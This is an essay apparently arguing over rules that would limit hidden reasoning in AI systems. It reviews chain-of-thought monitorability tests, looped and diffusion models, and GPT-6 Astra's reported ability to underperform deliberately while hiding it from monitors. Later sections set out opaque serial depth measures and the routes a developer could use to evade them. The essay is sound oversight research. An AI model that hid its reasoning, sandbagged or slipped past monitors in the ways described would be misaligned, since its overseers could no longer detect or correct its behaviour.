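OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced the tests behind the main results on both Astra and DiffusionGemma. A model does a task, and then a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. Guan, Wang and colleagues describe three kinds of test in *Monitoring Monitorability*:

- Intervention tests change something in the task, for example by adding a hint. The monitor has to tell whether the change influenced the model's answer.
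- Process tests use problems with only a few possible solutions, such as a proof that needs a particular theorem. The monitor has to find the steps the model took.
- Outcome-property tests start from a known fact about the result. If a coding task is impossible but the model's code passes the checks, the model must have cheated, and the monitor has to find evidence of it.

The score, g-mean², multiplies the share of real cases the monitor catches by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% of the cheating and clears 90% of the honest work scores 0.72, while one that flags every case scores zero.

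In these tests, monitors do much better when they can read the chain of thought than when they see only the model's actions. Longer chains of thought are also generally easier to monitor, so a fair comparison between two models needs chains of similar length. OpenAI released most of the datasets in April 2026 (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*), so other companies can run the same tests.

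The scores are not exact. OpenAI's staff read the cases in which Astra's monitor had failed on a test of whether a model gets the user's consent before it acts. They found that most were disagreements between the monitor and the grader and involved no hidden reasoning.

### Hidden states that people can translate

DiffusionGemma is the best evidence that a model can pass hidden states between steps and stay fairly transparent. It starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block repeatedly, rather than writing one token at a time. It can take up to 48 rounds, but 12 to 16 are usually enough. Between rounds it passes on the current tokens and, for each position, a list of numbers that people can't read directly. Google DeepMind adapted it from an ordinary model, Gemma 4 26B A4B, so the two could be compared.

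In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels and colleagues first treated those lists as unreadable. On that assumption, if DiffusionGemma uses all 48 rounds, its longest chain of unreadable computation is 28.6 times as long as Gemma's. They then tried to translate the lists into words. Each list is a weighted mixture of the model's current guesses for that position, so they kept the guesses with a probability above 3% and erased the differences among the rest. DiffusionGemma still did as well as before on tests of coding, mathematics and science.

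The remaining guesses were mostly easy to understand. The researchers checked answers to 800 real user prompts and found that, even in the earliest rounds, more than 85% of these guesses matched or closely resembled a word that ended up at or near the same position. If people can read these guesses, DiffusionGemma's unreadable chain is only 1.1 times as long as Gemma's.

Engels and colleagues also ran the OpenAI tests on both models and found them similarly monitorable, even though DiffusionGemma wrote shorter chains of thought, which should have put it at a disadvantage. But DiffusionGemma writes long answers one block at a time, starting each block from the finished text of the earlier ones, so across blocks it still reasons much like an ordinary model. The comparison also provides no evidence about cheating on impossible tasks, because DiffusionGemma never misbehaved in the one public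 test of that kind.

Some of DiffusionGemma's reasoning does disappear from the final text. The researchers asked the model to continue a number sequence but replace any final digit 3 with the word "Gold". In one run, it wrote the 3, used it to work out the later terms, and only then changed it to "Gold". A monitor would need access to the intermediate rounds to detect that 3, because the finished answer has "Gold" in its place.

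The researchers warn against applying their result to other designs. DiffusionGemma pulls its hidden numbers towards the ones that represent actual words before it passes them on, which is a large part of why the translation works. A model without that step could develop hidden states that nobody can translate, and so could a model like DiffusionGemma after a lot of reinforcement learning. A rule that banned every hidden state between steps would ban DiffusionGemma along with designs that are much harder to read.

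### Looking for hints in hidden reasoning

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) compared written and latent reasoning more directly in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* They used four versions of one small model, the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. One wrote out its steps, one answered at once, and two reasoned in hidden states, using methods called CODI and SIM-CoT. SIM-CoT ties each hidden state to a particular written step during training, while CODI supervises the hidden states more loosely.

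The researchers then added a hint to each question, such as a user saying what they thought the answer was. They counted a model as relying on the hint if it gave the hinted answer with the hint and a different answer without it. Some versions mostly ignored hints, so the researchers trained all of them to use hints more. The monitors saw only the hinted run and had to work out whether the hint had changed the answer.

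In mathematics problems, written reasoning helped reveal when a model had relied on the user's hint. For example, its steps might arrive at 50 before it answers 60, the number the user suggested. The last step contradicted the answer in 79% of cases in which the model relied on the hint, but in only 4% of other cases. The difference was smaller for common-sense questions, because a model can usually make a plausible case for any answer. There, the reasoning failed to mention the chosen option in 26% of cases in which the model relied on the hint and 7% of the others.

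The most reliable monitor overall was a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations instead of its text, here when the model gives its answer. The table shows how well probes did on questions from datasets they hadn't trained on. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| How the model reasons | Mathematics | Common-sense questions |
|---|---|---|
| Writes its steps | 0.91 | 0.76 |
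| Answers at once | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Hidden states (CODI) | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Hidden states (SIM-CoT) | 0.85 | 0.53 |

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the task and the monitor's access to the model's internals matter more than whether the reasoning is written or latent. The mathematics scores support this, but the common-sense results support it less well, because the probe for SIM-CoT was close to guessing. SIM-CoT's closer supervision was meant to make the hidden states easier to interpret, but when the researchers translated them back into text for these questions, they mostly got an empty phrase beginning with "People".

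Some defenders of written reasoning might say, with good reason, that this evidence is too weak to support a case for large latent-reasoning models. The models tested are tiny by current standards, none of them uses loops, and their reliance on hints was partly taught. A probe also needs labelled examples of the behaviour it is meant to detect, so it can't replace a person reading the reasoning and noticing a problem nobody had thought of.

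Probes can also mislead by picking up information that is already in the input. In *When Depth Adds Nothing*, Fatima trained a very small looped model on a task whose input sometimes leaked information about the reward. Probes detected the leak perfectly at every loop, but they did equally well on the model before reinforcement learning and on the raw input alone, so their success revealed nothing about the model's reasoning. Ferreira and colleagues avoided this problem by putting a hint in every test question, so that detecting one didn't help the monitor.

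### More loops in the same model

Fatima's looped model was tiny, and neither DiffusionGemma nor the models Ferreira and colleagues studied use recurrent depth, the technique reported in Astra. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, come closest to isolating its effect. They took ByteDance's Ouro models, which normally run their layers four times, and ran the layers six and eight times without changing the weights. In the 2.6-billion-parameter version, eight passes raise the total depth from 192 layers to 384.

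They gave the models questions in eight subjects, with either a user's guess at the answer or some extra information that should affect it. In the stress tests they also told the models to conceal this influence. The score is roughly the share of influenced answers for which a monitor reading the chain of thought could identify the influence. On five of the subjects, extra loops made little difference to it. On the other three, it fell. These are the results for the smaller Ouro model in one of the stress tests:

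| Subject | 4 loops | 8 loops |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |

Changes in accuracy or in how much the models wrote don't seem to explain the change in monitorability, since neither correlated significantly with it across all the subjects and stress tests. The models were about as accurate with eight loops as with four, and they didn't consistently write less. In one logic puzzle, a model referred to the user's guess 22 times with four loops, six times with six and not at all with eight, but gave the same answer each time.

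That is fairly good evidence that extra loops can make concealment easier. It is weaker evidence about models trained with eight loops from the start, since Ouro ran at twice its normal depth. And the models hid the influence because the researchers told them to.

Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang also compared Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs its layers twice, with six ordinary models of similar size or depth. When told to conceal the influence, Nanbeige averaged 78.8%, while the ordinary models ranged from 66.2% to 79.3%. Without that instruction, it did better than all of them. The models also differ in training data and much else, so the comparison can't show that loops are harmless, but it does show that a looped model isn't necessarily harder to monitor than the ordinary models people already use. In a September 2026 post cited in the same paper, Kuhn and colleagues reported the opposite for deep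 recurrent models in one setting.

Keeping a model shallow doesn't guarantee that it can be monitored either. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports cases in which a model needed written reasoning to get the answer, but a monitor still couldn't tell what had influenced the model. Two earlier experiments had found almost perfect monitoring when the written reasoning was necessary, perhaps because they used harder tasks. The new failures occurred at the lower levels of a scale that measures how much a model needs its written reasoning, and the researchers expect monitoring to work once that need is great enough. If they are right, an architecture rule protects monitoring of long, difficult plans much better than monitoring of small biases.

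### Pressure on the written reasoning

Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative without changing its architecture. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* explains that if reinforcement learning penalises problematic reasoning, a model can learn to hide that reasoning while keeping the behaviour. Suppose a company penalises a model whenever its written reasoning mentions taking a shortcut. The model might mention shortcuts half as often but still take just as many. Anyone who read only the reasoning would wrongly conclude that the model's behaviour had greatly improved.

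In 2026, OpenAI discovered that some of its grading models had seen the chains of thought of the models in training, but it found no measurable loss of monitorability. These graders scored about 1.5% of the attempts in the affected part of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training. According to Redwood Research's review, OpenAI found that seeing the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on the grades, and that monitorability scores stayed fairly constant. OpenAI also repeated the training of a second model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found that its monitorability score was unaffected.

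OpenAI then tested how much of this pressure a model can take before it changes what it writes. In all but one of these experiments, more samples were affected than in any released model, and the properties OpenAI measured didn't change substantially. Redwood's reviewer wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern he would otherwise have had about using the models.

The reviewer was also concerned about rare statements that an average score can miss. Suppose a model mentions a wish for power in one in a thousand of the affected attempts, and the grader marks it down only then. The model could learn to stop mentioning it while the rest of its reasoning, and its monitorability score, stayed the same. He guessed there was about a 3% chance that the accident had suppressed statements of this sort. A better estimate is hard to make because OpenAI keeps secret how much reinforcement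 learning it does, and even a small fraction of it may exceed the training in most academic experiments.

OpenAI's result doesn't show that pressure on the reasoning is harmless in general, since its graders mostly seem to have ignored the reasoning they could see. In earlier research, models learned to hide their reasoning in some experiments, while their reasoning stayed legible in others. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* proposes a framework for telling these situations apart before training starts.

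Redwood's review says that Anthropic made the same mistake as OpenAI, exposing the chain of thought to graders in 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Companies can also influence a model's reasoning without grading it. If they reward a model for producing clean answers, it may start to write cleaner reasoning too, and a model trained on an older model's output can inherit its habits. The reviewer thinks these indirect effects could easily be larger than the effect of OpenAI's accident. If so, a simple ban on grading the chain of thought would not prevent the larger threat.

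### Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol

More capable models can also do more without writing anything, even if their design and training methods stay the same. Engels and colleagues note that ordinary models have become better at combining several facts in a single step as they have grown. Astra continued this trend with an unusually large improvement.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used competition mathematics to test how well models solve problems without written reasoning. It estimated how long a person would need for the problems that each model solves half the time. The figure was 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, and 30.9 minutes for Astra. AISI cautioned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, an outside analysis, puts Astra's figure at probably 15 to 40 minutes but allows anything from 8 minutes to an hour.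 In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without chain of thought*, Subramani also found Astra much better than Sol at questions that require linking several facts.

OpenAI ran its monitorability tests on both models. Monitors that read only the chain of thought did worse with Astra at most lengths of text, though the gap narrowed as the text got longer. Most of the overall decline came from Astra writing less, often almost nothing. In three of the tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer texts of equal length.

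It stayed open in two others, one about destructive actions and the other about health questions in which a patient's opinion might sway the model. The patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the model's reasoning gave a justification that looked independent of that opinion. The Ouro models did much the same with extra loops, but ordinary models also rationalise, so we can infer little about the cause from the resemblance.

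Monitors given only the models' actions did better with Astra than with Sol, partly because Astra's final answers more often acknowledged what had influenced them. But in one test, Astra scored better only because it was worse at hiding confidential data. Monitors given everything, which is how OpenAI monitors Astra in practice, generally did worse with Astra than with Sol.

OpenAI also measured controllability, meaning how well a model can follow instructions about what its chain of thought looks like. A model that can follow such instructions might be able to keep incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning. In March, OpenAI had still described models' reasoning as generally "interpretable and easy to monitor".

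| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics without written reasoning (AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Control of reasoning between 750 and 1,250 tokens long (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Control of reasoning (AISI) | 48% | 93% |
| Deliberate underperformance that a monitor caught from the reasoning, after an instruction to hide it (OpenAI) | Nearly 100% | Below 11% |

The underperformance test used questions about dangerous knowledge. Both models lowered their accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9% when told to, but only Astra could do so without revealing in its text that it was underperforming deliberately.

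Longer reasoning was harder to hide. OpenAI gave the models a programming job and a secret mathematics problem that Astra needed between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve. Astra solved such problems, but a monitor that saw both its reasoning and its actions caught it every time. OpenAI concluded that Astra probably can't hide complex reasoning that it has to write down. The danger is therefore mostly in the reasoning Astra can do without writing it down, and the range of such reasoning has grown a lot.

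### Why Astra's results don't isolate recurrent depth

OpenAI says that architecture did not cause the rise in controllability, and Korbak has said the same about the whole decline in monitorability. The best published evidence is that Astra's control over its reasoning grew during reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier models. The architecture presumably stayed the same throughout, so something in the training must have contributed. OpenAI is also fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on the chain of thought.

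But a model's design can affect how much it gains from training. The same reinforcement learning might have produced less control in a shallower model. The loops could also be an indirect cause, if they improved Astra's ability to work without written reasoning and that ability made the text easier to control. This is plausible because OpenAI found that the ability and the control rose together, and that some architectural changes improve unwritten reasoning.

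We can't settle this by comparing Astra with Sol, because OpenAI changed several things at once. It reports better pretraining data and new reinforcement learning methods, and it reportedly added the loops as well. For example, the new training alone could have raised Sol's 3.6 minutes to 25, with the loops adding about six more, or it could have raised them only to 8, with the loops adding the rest. Either would produce Astra's 30.9 minutes, and OpenAI has published nothing that would show which is closer to the truth.

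Outsiders also don't know whether Astra's loops let early layers use stored results from later ones. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* points out that a model that does this could in principle write arbitrary filler while its real reasoning continued in the stored results. Pachocki's figure for Astra's depth rules that out only if it covers the whole chain of computation, not just a single token.

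### What a controlled comparison would look like

To isolate the effect of recurrence, researchers would train a set of models that are otherwise the same, with the same data in the same order, the same reinforcement learning, and the same rules about who or what may grade the reasoning. Four designs would be enough to start.

| Model | Layers | Passes per token | Hidden state carried to the next token |
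|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | 1 | No |
| B | 24 | 2 | No |
| C | 48 | 1 | No |
| D | 24 | 2 | Yes |

Comparing A with B shows the effect of adding a loop to an existing design. B and C have the same depth, so any difference between them comes from reusing the layers. Comparing B with D shows the effect of letting hidden reasoning continue from one token to the next. If B and C were equally hard to monitor, and both harder than A, depth would be the cause, and a ban on loops would not cover C.

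The researchers would also have to control for ability, because B will probably be a better model than A, and better models may write less reasoning whatever their design. So they should compare the models once after equal training and again at checkpoints where they score equally well with written reasoning. If B is still harder to monitor at equal ability, architecture has an effect of its own. If the gap disappears, the loop matters mainly because it makes the model more capable. A regulator might still care about that, but other ways of making the model equally capable would raise the same problem.

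The researchers would need to compare the designs at several sizes. Balesni worries that a new design could look harmless at first and then improve at hidden reasoning faster than the old one, and only a trend can show this. The researchers might train all four designs at 1 billion, 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. A gap of two points at every size would be reassuring, but gaps of two, six and fifteen points would be a good reason not to train a larger model, even if the largest one so far still passed every test.

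They would need to repeat the runs with different random starting points, since small differences in these scores can be noise. They would also need to include stress tests, because the Ouro results would have looked harmless without them. Training a second set of models with a mild, deliberate penalty on the written reasoning would also help. Such a penalty can teach a model to leave things out of that reasoning, and a deeper model may be better able to work without writing them down. If so, the penalty would harm B more than A, and tests that varied only the training or only the architecture would underestimate the risk.

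Universities could run the smallest of these experiments, since the open looped models have only a few billion parameters, but only a few companies could afford the largest. OpenAI may already have part of the answer, because developers usually compare a new design with the old one on small models before committing to a large training run. It could publish how much the loops changed monitorability in those comparisons without revealing how many loops Astra uses.

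## Can the regulated property be defined precisely?

Companies and courts can enforce an architecture rule only if they can tell which models break it. For most current designs, they can now do this by measuring the longest stretch of computation a model can run without producing anything readable. This measure works less well for memories and for messages between agents, because a short path can carry a lot of unreadable information.

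### Why naming a technique fails

The simplest rule would restrict a specific technique, such as recurrence, but that would cover fairly harmless designs. Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, usually carries a running hidden state from each token to the next, but a computer can get the same result by processing all the tokens in parallel. Sheffield and colleagues therefore count a Mamba model as only moderately deeper than a comparable transformer.

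A narrower definition would let variants through. Suppose a law banned feeding a model's final hidden state back to its input, as a full-bandwidth transformer does. *Attention Latent Feedback* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists ten designs that pass hidden states from one token to a later one. The law would not cover two of these: T²MLR, which sends the output of a middle layer to an earlier layer, and P2N, which connects the end of a group of layers to its start. In Xiong and colleagues' own design, every layer can read what the deeper layers produced for the previous token. This adds about 1.1% to the work of generating a token, and it raised the average test score of a model with 4 billion parameters from 45.1% to 47.0%. A developer could therefore avoid the ban by using one of several published designs.

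A law could instead ban designs whose unreadable computation can grow without limit, as one commenter suggests in *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*. But every real model has a maximum text length, so a hidden-state model that must stop after 10,000 tokens has a limit, though a very high one.

A useful rule has to measure how many layers a model runs between readable tokens, since counting total depth doesn't work either. Wang and colleagues point out that their feedback channel doesn't change how the total sequential work grows as a model writes. A 60-layer model that writes 10,000 tokens runs about 600,000 layers one after another, with or without the channel. In an ordinary transformer, however, that computation passes through a readable token every 60 layers.

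### Opaque serial depth, step by step

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed such a measure in March 2026. They start by treating the model as a circuit, a network of simple operations, such as addition and multiplication, that each take one or two numbers. The circuit's depth is the number of operations on its longest path. Operations that don't depend on each other can happen at the same time, so adding eight numbers requires a depth of only three. The circuit adds four pairs at once, then two pairs, then the last pair. In general, adding n numbers requires a depth of about log₂ n.

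Their small example has one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. The first layer takes two steps, multiplying the input by its weights and then applying a simple function. The second layer takes four steps because it also adds four numbers in two rounds. The output takes three more. These steps add up to a depth of 9, although the network performs 47 operations.

The next step is to mark the points in the circuit that people can read. In an ordinary language model, these are the prompt and every token the model writes. The opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path from one readable point to another that doesn't pass through a third.

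Strictly, a model's depth is the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function, so a company can't lower it by rewriting its code or changing what it calls a layer. The circuit can't be vastly larger than the model, because otherwise a giant table listing the answer to every possible input would make any model look shallow. Nobody knows a practical way to find the shallowest circuit for a large model, so researchers construct a valid one and report its depth as an upper bound. A model therefore complies if its bound is below a legal limit, and it might still comply if its bound is above the limit, since someone could find a shallower circuit.

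Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models by hand and with their automatic calculator:

| Model | Layers | Depth by hand | Depth by calculator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 | 14,856 |

The calculator's results are about 28% too high because it leaves out shortcuts, such as folding one more addition into a sum the circuit already computes. For the smallest model, the formula for depth is 4,370 + 8 log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens. Increasing T from 1,024 to 32,768 raises the depth only from 4,450 to 4,490, so an ordinary transformer gets hardly any deeper when it processes a longer text.

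Other designs behave very differently. In this table, L is the number of layers, T is the number of tokens, and D is the length of the list of numbers the model keeps for each token.

| Design | How opaque serial depth grows |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | L × (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network | (L + T) × log D |
| Reasoning in hidden states | L × hidden reasoning steps × (log T + log D) |
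| Text diffusion, if people can read the tokens between rounds | The depth of one round |
| Persistent unreadable memory | No limit in terms of L, T and D |

In a recurrent network, a path can go up to the next layer or across to the next token, but it can't go back down. Its maximum length is therefore the number of layers plus the number of tokens, or 10,060 for 60 layers and 10,000 tokens. If a model feeds its final hidden state back to the first layer, the path can go through every layer again for each token, so the maximum length is layers times tokens, or 600,000.

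### What a limit of twice the baseline would allow

Logarithms make these figures hard to picture, so the following invented example counts only layer-steps, meaning one pass through one layer.

| Model | Calculation | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer with 60 layers | 60 | 60 |
| Looped transformer that runs 20 layers once, 20 layers four times, and 20 layers once | 20 + (4 × 20) + 20 | 120 |
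| 60-layer model that feeds its full internal state forward over 10,000 tokens | 60 × 10,000 | About 600,000 |

Suppose a regulator sets the limit at 120 layer-steps, twice the depth of the ordinary transformer. The looped model just passes, but a fifth run through its middle layers would take it to 140. An ordinary transformer with 120 layers would also pass. The third model is 5,000 times over the limit. It could comply only by discarding its hidden state after every second token and starting again from the text.

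A limit of five or even fifty times the baseline would also exclude the third model, so the exact number matters mainly for loops and very deep ordinary transformers. A regulator that only wanted to stop long hidden reasoning could choose a generous limit and avoid most disputes about measurement. But if Geoffrey Irving is right that even a few hundred steps are too many, a generous limit would miss much of the danger.

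To establish that the looped model complies, the regulator would need to know how it stores and reuses its results, as well as the number of loops. Suppose the model's first run through the middle layers could read what the fourth run had stored for the previous token. The unreadable path could then grow by three runs, or 60 layer-steps, with every token. After 10,000 tokens, it would be about as long as the third model's.

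The baseline also has to be a fixed, public model, unlike GPT-4, which OpenAI used as the reference for Astra.

### What counts as readable

The choice of readable points can affect the result more than everything else in the calculation. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* reports that DiffusionGemma's depth is 1.1 times Gemma 4's if people can read what it passes between rounds and 28.6 times if they can't. A limit of twice Gemma 4's depth would allow the model in the first case and prohibit it in the second.

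Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave this choice to whoever uses the measure, but suggest two ways to make it. One is to test whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning by looking at the point in question. The other is to ask what training optimized it to do. In September 2026, Sheffield and colleagues turned the second approach into a specific standard, which they call NLS depth. For a step to count as readable, it has to meet four conditions:

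- The model first learned to produce this output by imitating material that people can understand. Code, images and the written reasoning of other models all qualify.
- Virtually every token it can use got its meaning from that training, apart from markers with a fixed meaning, such as one for the end of a text.
- The developers have not changed the model so that it treats the tokens as some other kind of data.
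- Training does not adjust the output as if it were a continuous quantity.

The last condition concerns backpropagation, the usual training method, which traces an error backwards through the computation and adjusts the weights along the way. If developers traced errors from a later step back through a written token, training could turn the token into whatever numbers most helped that step. Sheffield and colleagues think the first three conditions already rule this out, but they state it separately because it's such a likely way for readable steps to become unreadable.

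These conditions exclude Coconut, abstract chain of thought and the full-bandwidth transformer. They also exclude token superposition, in which a model feeds itself a weighted mixture of several candidate tokens instead of choosing one. The two definitions differ here. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count such mixtures as readable because, they argue, the mixtures still consist of ordinary tokens and the training is unchanged. A 60-layer model that reasons this way for 1,000 steps has a depth of 60 layer-steps by their standard and 60,000 by Redwood's, so a law would have to specify which standard applies.

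Both definitions count text diffusion as readable if the model passes only words between rounds. Sheffield and colleagues suspect people would still find it much harder to follow than ordinary written reasoning, because a whole page can change at once. They suggest a stricter definition could limit a model to writing a few tokens at a time.

### What NLS depth shows about existing models

Redwood's circuits can be shallower than Google DeepMind's because each operation can be any function that turns two 32-bit numbers into one. A circuit can contain up to 10²⁶ operations, far more than current models need. These rules allow shortcuts such as packing two 16-bit numbers together. For Gemma 3 1B, Sheffield and colleagues get a depth of 1,954, less than half the 4,490 that Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated by hand.

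A law that set the limit at "5,000 steps" would therefore be meaningless unless it also specified the method of measurement. A ratio between the company's model and the reference model is safer, if the company measures both by the same method and looks equally hard for shortcuts in each.

For a standard transformer, NLS depth is roughly

L × (4 log₂ D + log₂ S + 17),

where S is the length of the text and each logarithm is rounded up. For Gemma 3 1B, this gives 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976, very close to the detailed calculation. The number of layers makes most of the difference, and Sheffield and colleagues found that depth and layer count are strongly correlated in open-weight models.

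No open-weight model that reasons in text has an NLS depth above 17,000, and depth has grown slowly. It rises roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters a model uses for each token. Developers who follow the standard scaling advice increase that number with the square root of training compute, so depth grows roughly with the eighth root of compute. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, depth will grow by about 22% a year and double every three to four years. A limit at twice the depth of today's deepest model would therefore leave ordinary transformers several years of growth.

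Two models are unusually deep for their number of layers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 61 layers, and each one twice runs a repeated calculation that adds 100 steps, for a total of 12,200. But each calculation works on only 16 numbers and uses no learned weights, so the model couldn't use it for hidden planning. Sheffield and colleagues call counting these steps as depth a flaw in their definition. Kimi-K3's extra depth comes from a form of attention related to recurrent networks, which they find somewhat concerning. A regulator would need a way to grant exceptions for cases like DeepSeek's. The company could apply for one by disclosing how many operations and learned weights the deep part uses, without revealing the rest of its design.

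### Why the figure can be settled before training

An assessor can work out NLS depth from the architecture, the training recipe and the planned settings for use, so a company can know whether a model will comply before paying to train it. With a very unusual design, people may still have to judge whether a step counts as readable, but Sheffield and colleagues expect this to take less judgement than measuring monitorability directly.

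Ordinary post-training doesn't change the NLS depth, even if it turns the reasoning into gibberish. A company can use prompting, distillation and reinforcement learning, penalize long reasoning, or even train the model on its own chain of thought. Sheffield and colleagues considered requiring the text to stay legible but decided against it, because a company can't know in advance how much reinforcement learning will garble it. Such a requirement would also encourage companies to train the chain of thought to look like clean English, which could make it a less accurate record of the model's reasoning.

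A model with a low NLS depth therefore can't do very long chains of reasoning without writing, but people may still be unable to understand what it writes. The rule would still need tests of the finished model to catch a loss of legibility.

A calculation made before training is also valid only for the settings it assumed. An operator could later raise the number of loops or use Recirculation, a technique on Xiong and colleagues' list that adds a feedback link when the model runs. Sheffield and colleagues recommend tracking the greatest depth a company uses in practice. A rule could limit that depth and require a new calculation before any change that would increase it.

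### Ways around a depth limit

A developer could try to disguise hidden reasoning as text. Natural language autoencoders, a recent interpretability tool, turn a model's internal states into written explanations and then reconstruct the states from the text. Suppose a company put one between every two reasoning steps and trained the whole system to solve hard problems. The log would contain English text, but the text could become an arbitrary code for the internal states. If the reconstruction were nearly perfect, the system would work just like one that passed the states directly from step to step.

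Redwood's third condition excludes this system because its developers trained it to represent internal states in its text. An inspector who saw only the output could easily miss this, so the definition depends on the training recipe. Rewording the text to see whether performance drops wouldn't reliably reveal the encoding either, since a developer could train the system to encode those states in the meaning of the sentences instead of the exact words.

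Sheffield and colleagues also describe a more formal rule that needs no judgement about training. It would count as readable any point where the model outputs only a few bits. The rule would still exclude Coconut, but it would allow abstract chain of thought, whose invented tokens carry few bits and have no human meaning. They think this might be acceptable if designs like Coconut turn out to be the ones companies want to use.

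Distillation is harder to deal with. A company could train a very deep model, use it to produce millions of written solutions, and train a shallow model on them. The shallow model would have a low NLS depth, but it might have learned something it could never have discovered while people were reading its text, such as how to hide messages in ordinary sentences. The deep model may never be released to the public. A rule could go beyond the disclosure that Sheffield and colleagues suggest and apply the limit to any model whose output a company trains on. That would cover the deep model, but it would also restrict research models that no customer uses.

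When a model changes its own weights during a task, it is unclear where reasoning ends and training begins. Sheffield and colleagues count such changes towards NLS depth. They are less worried about a model that only practises predicting the text it has just read than about one that developers have trained in advance to make useful updates. A model trained this way could learn to store its unfinished reasoning in its weights.

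The proposed exemption for training between tasks seems reasonable if a model is updated monthly. But an agent that updated its weights after every one-minute task could carry a lot of information forward through the updates. A rule would have to treat a series of tasks as a single task if the updates between them served mainly to pass along unfinished work.

### Measuring what a model can do without writing

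Regulators could instead limit no-CoT capability, measured by how well a model solves problems without writing out any reasoning. This is closer to what people worry about, and testing it would detect some gains that don't change depth, such as if distillation or better training data made a shallow model much better at silent planning. Astra's results show how much the two measures can differ. Its time on AISI's mathematics test was more than eight times its predecessor's, even though OpenAI puts its depth within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

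The score is harder to define precisely, though. A model may score below its ability when testers tell it to answer at once, or it may underperform deliberately. Redwood Research suggests fine-tuning it on a large set of similar tasks first, but heavy fine-tuning can teach a model new abilities. Suppose a model solves 20-minute problems after light fine-tuning and 45-minute problems after heavy fine-tuning. If the limit is 30 minutes, the amount of fine-tuning determines whether the model is legal. Testers would have to fix that amount in advance, and a new architecture might need a different kind of preparation.

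The choice of problems matters too, because skill at mental arithmetic may be a poor guide to the most worrying abilities, such as subverting oversight or communicating secretly with other agents. Redwood would ideally concentrate on those abilities.

A company also can't know a model's no-CoT capability score before training it, so depth is a better test for deciding whether a training run may start. The score is still a useful check before the company uses the trained model. If it is much higher than for earlier models of similar depth, the depth calculation may have missed something.

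### Memory and communication between agents

Opaque serial depth covers some kinds of memory well. Suppose a 60-layer agent saves its internal states at the end of each day, then loads them the next morning and processes them further. After 30 days, the longest unreadable path is about 1,800 layer-steps. If the agent kept written notes instead, a new path would start from the text each morning, and the longest would stay at 60 layer-steps.

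The measure works badly when agents share their KV caches. In an ordinary transformer, only higher layers can use a cached result. This can remain true when another agent reads the cache, so the longest path stays at about 60 layer-steps even with a thousand agents connected. Yet an overseer reading the agents' messages could miss most of what they exchanged. Redwood Research's disclosure plan is meant to fill this gap in the measure.

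Sheffield and colleagues therefore propose a second measure, the largest amount of computation that one or more models perform together without readable text between them. Suppose 1,000 agents each perform 10¹⁸ operations on part of a job. If they communicate only in text, the largest opaque system is one agent, with at most 10¹⁸ operations. If they all share hidden states, it's the whole group, with 10²¹. The measure also rises whenever companies use bigger models, so a fixed limit would soon cover ordinary models. The measure would be more useful for spotting sudden jumps when a company connects many agents.

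A rule on memory and communication would also need to define what it covers. The definition could start with any information that a model stores or sends in unreadable form and that a later session or another agent then uses. This is too broad, because it would cover the KV cache of a long instruction, which many companies save so that they don't have to process the instruction again for every user. It could also cover the lists of numbers that search systems often store to represent documents, even though these systems use the numbers only to find the right document and then give the model its text.

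The rule could exempt a stored state if the model receiving it could rebuild the same state by reading text it already has, in one ordinary pass through its layers. This would exempt a saved instruction, because the model could get the same information from the words, but not a cache built from another agent's private work. The rule needs the single-pass condition because a hidden-state model could also rebuild its earlier reasoning from the original prompt, but only by repeating all the hidden steps.

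For states that are not exempt, the rule would need separate limits on how long a chain of unreadable updates can get and on how much computation agents can link together. It would also have to define what resets the chain. A written summary would count as a reset only if the agent then discarded the stored states and continued from the summary alone. If it kept both, the summary could leave out information the agent still had in the stored states.

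Drafters might also want to treat slow memories more leniently. Sheffield and colleagues consider a version that would exempt unreadable loops that take only one step a day or a week, since fast loops allow much more hidden reasoning. Under this version, an assistant could keep a hidden record of a user's habits and update it every night. But over a year of nightly updates, an agent could still develop a plan that it never wrote down, and their main definition counts every step, however slow.

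## Can compliance be verified?

An inspector who has a model's code needs only seconds to calculate a bound on the model's depth. Confirming that the company really runs this code and has no undisclosed models is much harder. If the company cooperates, interviews and inspections can remove much of the doubt on both points. To catch a company or government determined to cheat, inspectors would need technical checks that researchers have tried only on a small scale or not at all.

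### What an architecture leaves behind

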